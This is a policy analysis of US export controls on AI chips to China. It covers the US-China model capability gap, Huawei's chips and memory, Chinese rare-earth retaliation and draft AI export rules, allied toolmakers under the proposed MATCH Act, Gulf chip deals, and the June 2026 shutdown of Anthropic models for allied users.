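Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, put it at 2.7 percent in April, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October and called that the lowest on record. These figures are inconsistent, and such percentages mean little unless readers know the scale. For example, K3 scores about 3 percent below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but adding 100 points to every score would cut that gap to 2 percent without changing either model.

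Benchmarks may understate the lag for several reasons. Developers can train for particular tests, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. His median guess was a lag of six months, while the newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five.

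Release dates can mislead too. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* includes the argument that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, whereas Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. Comparing completion dates instead would add a couple of months to the lag.

Other errors can overstate the American lead. Epoch AI's September list omits models from ByteDance, one of China's leading developers, so the best Chinese model may be missing. CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which measures their full ability rather than what ordinary customers get. Most tests also cover only the original versions of open-weight models, which users improve after release.

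The lag in practical ability is probably somewhat longer than the headline index suggests, particularly for long programming and hacking tasks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees, and titled his report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His claim is defensible for some tests but hard to reconcile with the results of the private ones.

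### The case that controls work

Chinese executives have said for years that they lack chips. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Such statements deserve some weight, because admitting a shortage helps supporters of the controls make their case. But executives may also want more state support or an excuse for a late model. And while the statements show that chips are scarce, they don't show how much sooner a model would have appeared with more of them.

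Chan told Congress that the controls had "helped to slow China's AI development in the near term" by making large-scale computing harder to get. His account of the mechanism is convincing, but he doesn't estimate the delay, and he names limited capital as a second cause of the computing shortage. Capital matters a great deal for the smaller companies. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, enough for 3,500 chips at $30,000 each if it bought nothing else. Lifting the controls would do more for Alibaba or ByteDance, which could afford to buy in bulk.

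### The case that they fail or backfire

Critics answer that scarcity taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Chan describes several of their methods:

- **Mixture of experts:** the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek V3 does.
- **Sparse attention:** the model compares each token with a selection of the earlier ones instead of all of them, which makes long documents cheaper to process.
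- **Quantisation:** the developer stores weights as shorter numbers. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4 bits for many of its weights, so they take up a quarter of the memory that 16-bit numbers would need.

These gains are real, but the controls have backfired on model quality only if the extra efficiency they caused outweighs the lost chips. Suppose the controls leave a developer with 40 percent of the computing it would otherwise have had, and the pressure makes it 50 percent more efficient than it would otherwise have become. Its effective compute is then 0.4 × 1.5, or 60 percent of what it would have had without the controls. At tenfold yearly growth, that is a delay of just under three months. To break even, the developer would have to become two and a half times as efficient as it would have been without the controls.

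Chinese developers surely would have made some of these efficiency gains without the controls. American developers and chipmakers are also moving to shorter number formats, as Chan notes, even though they have more chips. And because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, American developers can use them on far larger clusters.

Recent Kimi models are better evidence that the controls have failed to stop Chinese progress than that they have sped it up. K3 came out nearly four years after the first rule and was within about five months of the frontier, which counts against the prediction that the controls would keep China years behind. The controls could still have delayed Chinese AI by several months, and distillation may have supplied some of K3's ability.

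In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that restrictions raised the value of models that anyone can download and adapt, and so encouraged China to build an open ecosystem around them. To test this, they counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects, or made copies to work on, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around chip export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

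The comparison with American developers helps account for worldwide enthusiasm for AI, but not for events that affected China alone. For example, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the same month that DeepSeek released R1, and either could have sent Chinese developers to GitHub. China's five-year plan was also promoting open-source software before October 2022. The effect is small, at about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and forks show interest rather than capability. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused it.

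Even if their argument is right, the controls may also have slowed China's best models by some months while helping its open models win users around the world. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers use Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do, although US patents hardly mention them. Whether slower progress in exchange for wider adoption would be good for Washington depends on how much it values a lead at the frontier compared with influence over the models everyone else builds on.

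### What would separate the two readings

The evidence suggests that the controls have modestly delayed Chinese AI. Chip limits have very probably reduced the computing available to large Chinese developers, and it would be surprising if that had not slowed them at all. Judging by the measured lag, the delay for the best models of mid-2026 was at most about half a year, or perhaps eight months if the private tests are the better guide. Poorer access to capital, a later start and American skill must account for part of that lag. The controls have probably had a larger effect on how many customers Chinese companies can serve, but nobody has measured it well.

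If compute is decisive, the lag should grow as the American data centres paid for in 2026 come into use. It should grow first on long tasks in which a model must generate a lot of text, and more slowly on school mathematics. If efficiency can make up for missing chips, the lag should stay near half a year even as the compute gap widens.

The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 percent chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, a level an American model first reached in April 2026. If none does, the lag will be more than ten months, which would favour the view that the controls work. A Chinese model reaching 160 in time would be weaker evidence for the critics, because if it did so only in March it would still be nearly a year behind.

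Changes in the rules offer a better test, since they affect some Chinese companies more than others. Existing foreign data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences for their Chinese customers. If companies that relied on rented chips then fall behind those that own theirs, access to compute is the likely cause. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could provide the reverse test if Beijing lets them in. Companies that receive them should release better models sooner, or serve more customers at lower prices, than similar companies that don't. Either comparison requires companies to reveal how many chips they have and what they use them for, which few now do.

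## China's responses and its own levers

Washington has licensed hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200 chips for export to China, but Beijing has kept most of them out. China's leaders are accepting a shortage of computing power so that domestic chipmakers have customers. They also control minerals that American factories need, and Chinese developers give away models that compete with those American companies sell.

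### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The table gives their total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed in the American rules, calculated from the specifications and release dates that Huawei had announced by September 2025:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | 2025 |
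| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 9,600 | planned for late 2027 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 2024 |

Huawei's Ascend 960 would match the computing speed of Nvidia's H200 and double its memory bandwidth, but Nvidia's B300 already has about three and a half times the 960's total processing performance (TPP). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved the training version's release three quarters earlier. The company admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

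Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) cites its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend chips into one system, as evidence that good design can soften the effect of export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that this system had about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent and drew about 3.9 times the power. China has enough electricity to manage the extra power use. The bigger drawback is that the system needs more than five times as many chips, which are in short supply in China.

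Chinese factories can't easily make more AI chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment. Each extra pass takes machine time and risks misaligning the pattern. Huawei also relied on old stock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei through front companies. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so the dies were enough for about a million chips, but the supply from TSMC has stopped.

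High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the processor, may be an even tighter limit. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume and that Huawei has not named the source of the memory it ships. In December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to find their own memory, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. That would be hard for Chinese customers, because the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory need an American licence to sell it to China.

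In February 2027, Huawei's researchers plan to present a memory stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the newest standard, HBM4. Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, so the stack could match HBM4 with memory running at half the speed. But it would be hard to manufacture because the design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so the factory can't discard bad dies first. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 percent of the stacks will (0.9⁵), even if the bonding causes no faults. Getting from a conference paper to production would also take much more work.

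### Turning away American chips

Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips almost as soon as Washington allowed them again. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" that could track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, the central requirement of the Chip Security Act, which they had introduced in May. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips.

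Beijing applies the policy selectively and has let in a few H200s. Tang and Tran point out that it can approve imports one buyer at a time, or require buyers to also purchase Chinese chips. A company could then cover part of its shortage with H200s, while Huawei kept an order it would otherwise have lost.

By holding back H200s, Beijing was denying Chinese developers about as much computing power as Huawei, its leading chipmaker, could produce in a year, or more. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November have a combined total processing performance of about 9.5 billion. Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, which comes to between 3.5 billion and 9 billion.

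Huawei gains customers from the policy. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report from ServerNews, though Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, to dominate China's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the Chinese share to eventually reach 90%. Market share is a poor guide to supply, however, because Huawei's share rises if officials keep Nvidia out, even if Huawei makes no more chips and Chinese developers have fewer in total.

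The stockpile in Hong Kong supports Tang and Tran's finding that H200 sales were not changing China's drive to make its own chips, and Feith's view that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. Chen and Chen argue that American controls speed up China's move toward self-reliance, which is plausible for private companies. Alibaba and ByteDance had good reason to prefer Nvidia's chips and software while supplies were secure. After the bans and reversals of 2025, an engineer choosing which chip to write programs for had to consider that either government might cut off Nvidia's supply.

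### Rare earths and other minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting exports of rare earths, which has little to do with AI. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in small amounts in magnets, lasers, electronics and weapons, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, as China and the United States raised tariffs on each other, Beijing began requiring an export licence for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric cars and missiles working at high temperatures.

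The effects came within weeks. Chinese customs data show that by May exports of rare-earth magnets had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago sport-utility plant for a week because it was short of magnets. American chip controls have never stopped a Chinese company that abruptly, because a data centre cut off from new chips can keep running on its old ones and loses only its planned growth, while a car factory uses up magnets every day and may hold only a few weeks' supply.

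China also gives up little income by restricting mineral exports. The US Geological Survey put American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals at about $170 million in 2024, while Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in its financial year to January 2025. The United States therefore has much more income to lose from a chip ban than China has from a mineral ban, which makes the Chinese threat easier to believe.

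In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, Beijing announced much broader export controls. They added five more rare earths, some processing equipment and certain battery and diamond materials. Beijing also claimed authority for the first time over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, in some cases even if the rare earths made up only 0.1 percent of the goods' value. BIS's usual threshold for American parts is far higher. Applications to use the materials to make advanced chips would have faced case-by-case review, so Beijing could have put pressure on Nvidia's suppliers.

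Most of the October rules never took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments suspended their newest controls for a year, according to Caixin's *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025). On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so officials can slow shipments of the original seven metals without announcing anything.

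In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing imposed a separate export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the suspension until 27 January 2027 but kept a ban on sales of dual-use items to the American military.

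Restricting mineral exports also weakens China's leverage over time because it pushes the United States to develop other supplies, much as chip bans encourage Huawei to develop its own chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But the company's large new magnet plant was not due to start up until 2028, and the heavier elements are harder to find outside China. Beijing also tries to make its supplies harder to replace by keeping the know-how at home, as Washington does with its limits on chipmaking tools. It banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, and in July 2025 it added methods for extracting gallium and lithium and for making battery cathodes to its list of controlled technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on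 Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

### Why Chinese developers give models away

A shortage of chips gives a company an added reason to publish its model's weights, because people who download the model supply their own computing power, while API customers use the company's. Open release lets a Chinese developer win users in Brazil or Kenya without owning chips there. It also reassures customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company, because they can run the model on their own machines.

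On the diplomatic side, Chen and Chen write that Alibaba's cloud business had supplied its Qwen models to more than 10,000 companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America by 2024. They also cite Chinese spending on cables and other digital infrastructure, and think these efforts give China influence that does not depend on having the best chips. Both work at Chinese institutions and published the essay through a think tank attached to the state-run China Daily, which says it does not necessarily share their views.

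The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has a similar view of the strategy's strength. *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026) quotes it as distinguishing a "digital loop", in which developers use advanced chips to train better models, from a "physical loop", in which factories use models and produce data for improving them. Export controls restrict the digital loop but barely affect the physical one. A Chinese car plant using a cheap open model can gather data that no American developer has. It is less clear how much that data improves frontier models, since a record of welding faults may help a factory robot without making a chatbot better at mathematics.

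### Limits on China's own models

In July 2026 it looked as though Beijing might abandon this strategy. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries the report, says the talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about controls on training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

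One motive was fear of American models, as Reuters' sources said officials worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that Beijing was also growing concerned about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. Jamison took the reports as a sign that China was about to hoard its technology, and said hoarding would be a mistake that would reduce its influence.

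A much narrower proposal followed on 16 October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry, proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised list comes into force. A company must register with the ministry before selling or licensing one of these technologies abroad, or before passing control of the technology's Chinese owner to a foreigner. It must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The requirement also covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

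The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. Most other cases depend on how a company supplies its model. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, give the ministry's explanation for models in the restricted category:

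| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Not an export |
| Publication as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not apply to Kimi K3 weights that people have already downloaded. The ministry also promises to ease exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. This fits China's aim of using AI to build friendly relations with other countries.

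The Chinese ministry does not treat foreigners' use of a model through an API as an export. BIS held the same position for years, but the Commerce Department abandoned it in June when it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as an export. A foreign business that depends on a Chinese model would, at least on paper, be in less danger of suddenly losing access. But even with automatic licences, officials would learn what a company is about to publish, and they could later make approval less automatic. The draft's boundaries are also uncertain, because it would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which any strong general model can do to some extent.

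China's government has acted more firmly on companies and people. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China that had moved abroad. New rules in June tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The Straits Times reports that officials have also investigated other start-ups that left China and extended travel restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies.

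These measures keep skills in the country, but they may also drive them out earlier. A founder who expects Beijing to block a sale to an American buyer has a reason to start the company in Singapore. The travel curbs could also hurt American research. Chen and Chen cite evidence that American AI research has the most impact when it is done with Chinese colleagues, while China's most influential partnerships are with countries other than the United States.

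### Chips and minerals at the negotiating table

Since late 2024 the two governments have repeatedly answered each other's controls, and sometimes withdrawn them together:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs; requires licences for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
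| May–July 2025 | Blocks chip-design software, then restores it; lets H20 sales resume | Promises faster rare-earth licences |
| September–October 2025 | Extends Entity List limits to subsidiaries | Announces the broad rare-earth rules |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule | Suspends the October rules and the metals ban |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opens the way for H200 sales | Holds back most imports |
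| November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centres with Chinese customers | Extends both suspensions into January 2027 |

The clearest trade was over chip design software. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told the three main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China. Negotiators met in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports, and Washington lifted the software restriction in early July. The swap of November 2025 worked similarly. In both cases, each side mostly gave up a control it had only just imposed. Neither trade removed the US chip limits of 2022 and 2023 or China's April 2025 licensing requirements.

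*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States overestimates the leverage its chip controls provide. In its view, chips are not a permanent chokepoint because smugglers get around the controls, developers find ways to use less computing power, and success depends increasingly on how quickly a country puts AI to use. The article recommends combining limits on hardware with checks on who uses models and rented computing power.

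Those are mainly reasons to doubt that controls will delay China for long, but a bargaining chip only has to be worth more to Beijing than the concession Washington wants while the talks last. The H200 has not been worth even that much to Beijing. Washington offered it, Beijing turned away most of the shipments, and no Chinese concession in return has come to light.

Design software passed the test because Chinese chip designers had no good substitute ready. High-bandwidth memory might pass too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its limits on this memory as part of a trade deal, and by December 2026 Huawei was asking its customers to find their own supply. Beijing seems to want what it needs to make AI chips more than finished American ones. Chatham House is therefore right about the chips the administration has offered, but too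 sweeping about the controls as a whole. The problem for Washington is that selling memory and chipmaking tools would also do the most to end China's shortage.

Minerals have been a more effective lever for Beijing, but they have not blocked every new US restriction. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, as *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports, and at the White House in September. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised an extension of their truce in early November. A week later, just before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, BIS announced its rule on foreign data centres despite the threat of a rare-earth cut-off.

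China answered the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for a return to consultation. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and objected in particular to interference in China's trade with third countries. The complaint is fair, but Beijing's own suspended rare-earth rules would apply to foreign companies in much the same way.

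A week after those statements, Beijing renewed its suspension of the metals ban. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets this as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, told the Global Times that it showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing also preserved the near-term threat of restrictions by extending both suspensions for two months instead of another year. They expire in January, before the 17 February deadline in the American rule on foreign data centres.

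## Allies and other countries

The United States cannot by itself keep advanced AI from China. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that every advanced chip factory needs, data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf hold American chips that Chinese companies may want to rent, and customers everywhere choose between American and Chinese models. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal authority over many of the goods involved, but Washington still relies on other governments to enforce its controls.

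### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

Lithography machines use light to print the patterns on a chip. The Dutch company ASML leads the market, and Nikon and Canon of Japan sell less advanced machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in making machines that add and etch layers of material.

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

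line width = *k* × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the factory's process. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, while its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33. If *k* is 0.3, the finest lines are about 43 nanometres wide with DUV and 12 with EUV. SMIC gets finer patterns from DUV by printing in several passes, so DUV machines are the most valuable lithography tools China can still buy.

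ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch government withheld the necessary licence in 2019 under American pressure. In January 2023, after months of talks, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to match parts of the American controls of October 2022. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for its more advanced DUV machines in September. Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 49 percent in early 2024.

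The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service machines in China that they no longer allow them to sell there. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in factories known to make advanced chips, which American toolmakers are not allowed to do. When BIS extended its authority over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. Some controls also apply only to named Chinese companies. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that Beijing uses front companies to get around these controls.

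### What the MATCH Act would force

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. It would write the existing equipment controls into law, so that no president could lift them alone. It would also require agencies to list the "chokepoint" tools and factories that need controls. The original bill gives them 60 days to do this, and the committee text from the US House of Representatives (2026) gives them 90. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing the chokepoint tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

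The bill could do the most damage to Chinese chipmaking by restricting servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at the factories full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without them. But most of these engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to obtain. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill is unclear on whether those suppliers could continue to deliver. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might eventually supply the lasers instead. China's own etching and deposition tools are close to good enough for advanced chips, but its lithography machines are not.

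China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, though IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the share at about a fifth. Up to $9 billion of the company's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in making this argument, which is more plausible for etching tools, where Chinese rivals are close behind, than for lithography.

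The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding export restrictions for its allies. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen as saying in Beijing that the government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against it in Washington in the second week of December. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation.

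Washington lost a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less trouble, because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and because the bill threatens particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. The bill's sponsors can also point out that American toolmakers have given up business that foreign competitors kept.

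The annual defence bill includes a softened version. Chris McGuire, cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, says it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China.

If the bill passes, the administration will find it harder to offer Beijing chipmaking tools, which China seems to want more than finished American chips. But the law could help American negotiators refuse Chinese requests, since they could blame Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he finds it useful to tell his Chinese counterparts that a matter is up to Congress.

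### How allied aims differ from American ones

Sullivan and Bateman (2025), in *China Decoupling Beyond the United States*, compared Germany, Japan and India, the largest economies after the United States and China. (This is Joshua Sullivan, not President Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan.) All three countries had tightened their policies towards China over the previous five years, for different reasons:

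| Country | Main concerns | Restrictions on Chinese firms | Position on chip tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Industrial competition; sabotage in a crisis | Closer checks on investment; second thoughts about Huawei | Had not joined US efforts to limit sales |
| Japan | Military threat; pressure through supplies | Huawei ban; limits on investment | Matched parts of the US controls after long talks |
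| India | Border dispute; dependence on Chinese imports | Bans on 321 apps and on Huawei's 5G equipment | Controls no important supply |

All three mainly wanted to make themselves less vulnerable, and none had set out on its own to slow China's technological progress. Their relations with China usually influenced their policies more than American pressure did. In 2019, for example, Germany refused American requests to ban Huawei, but it reconsidered in 2023 as its own fear of Chinese sabotage grew. Japan began finding other sources of rare earths after China restricted supplies during a territorial dispute in 2010.

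Chip tools are a difficult subject for US allies, partly because of who benefits from the restrictions. A government that bans Huawei from its telephone network reduces a risk to itself. But when the Netherlands stops ASML from repairing a machine in Shanghai, it extends the American lead, while ASML loses revenue and the Dutch risk retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in late 2025, Beijing retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents ran short of simple chips.

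Washington could try to persuade allies that Chinese AI threatens them directly, pay them for lost sales, or compel them to cooperate. Sullivan and Bateman found that detailed American intelligence had sometimes persuaded Germany to cooperate on investment controls when general warnings had not. The Senate version of the MATCH Act emphasizes incentives more than the House version does, but ChinaTalk finds the two otherwise identical.

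### The AI Exports Program and the Gulf agreements

The United States also tries to win countries over by offering them its technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The aim is to spread American AI abroad before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. This offer is similar to the "carrot" in Amodei's entente.

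*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Government support for such deals takes money or diplomatic effort but gains the United States no additional influence. The program is more useful where a country would otherwise buy from Huawei, or where American companies would not invest without help because the customers are too poor or the risks too high.

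There is little public evidence of completed packages under the program. The biggest agreements, with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, two months before his order. The Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, they accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2.2 gigawatts of data centres on similar terms.

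Deliveries started on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to each of Humain and G42, the leading Emirati AI company. If each chip is counted as one B300, 35,000 of them have a total processing performance of about 1.96 billion, roughly two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. But at about 2 kilowatts per chip, they would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned Emirati campus's power capacity. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the Emirates.

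The Emirates show how access to chips can serve as leverage over a third country. American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties to China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. No Chinese supplier could have offered as many comparable chips. Most of the chips for the large campus have yet to arrive, so Washington can also withhold them if the Emirates break the terms. The drawback is that American companies and their allies may come to rely on computing power in the Gulf, under a government that also has close ties to Beijing.

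The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains among friendly countries. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on 23 June 2026, the same week he was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Joining the group does not commit a country to slowing China down, and the two positions are consistent for a government that wants secure supplies and control over its own exports.

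### What allied users lost in June 2026

The June order that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first made no exception for allies. Businesses that had built Fable into their work had to stop mid-task, including those that reached it through a large cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure did not help, because Anthropic was obeying an order it could not change, and that customers generally had no remedy under their contracts. Commerce also excluded allied institutions when it first allowed access to Mythos 5 again.

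Most users could switch to another model, and Fable returned in less than three weeks, so the immediate harm was mostly lost work and interrupted services. The harm would have been more serious for a hospital or power company that relied on Fable to defend its network during an attack, because attackers using an open-weight model would still have had access to it.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. European leaders met Amodei and President Trump at a G7 summit in France that month, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive.

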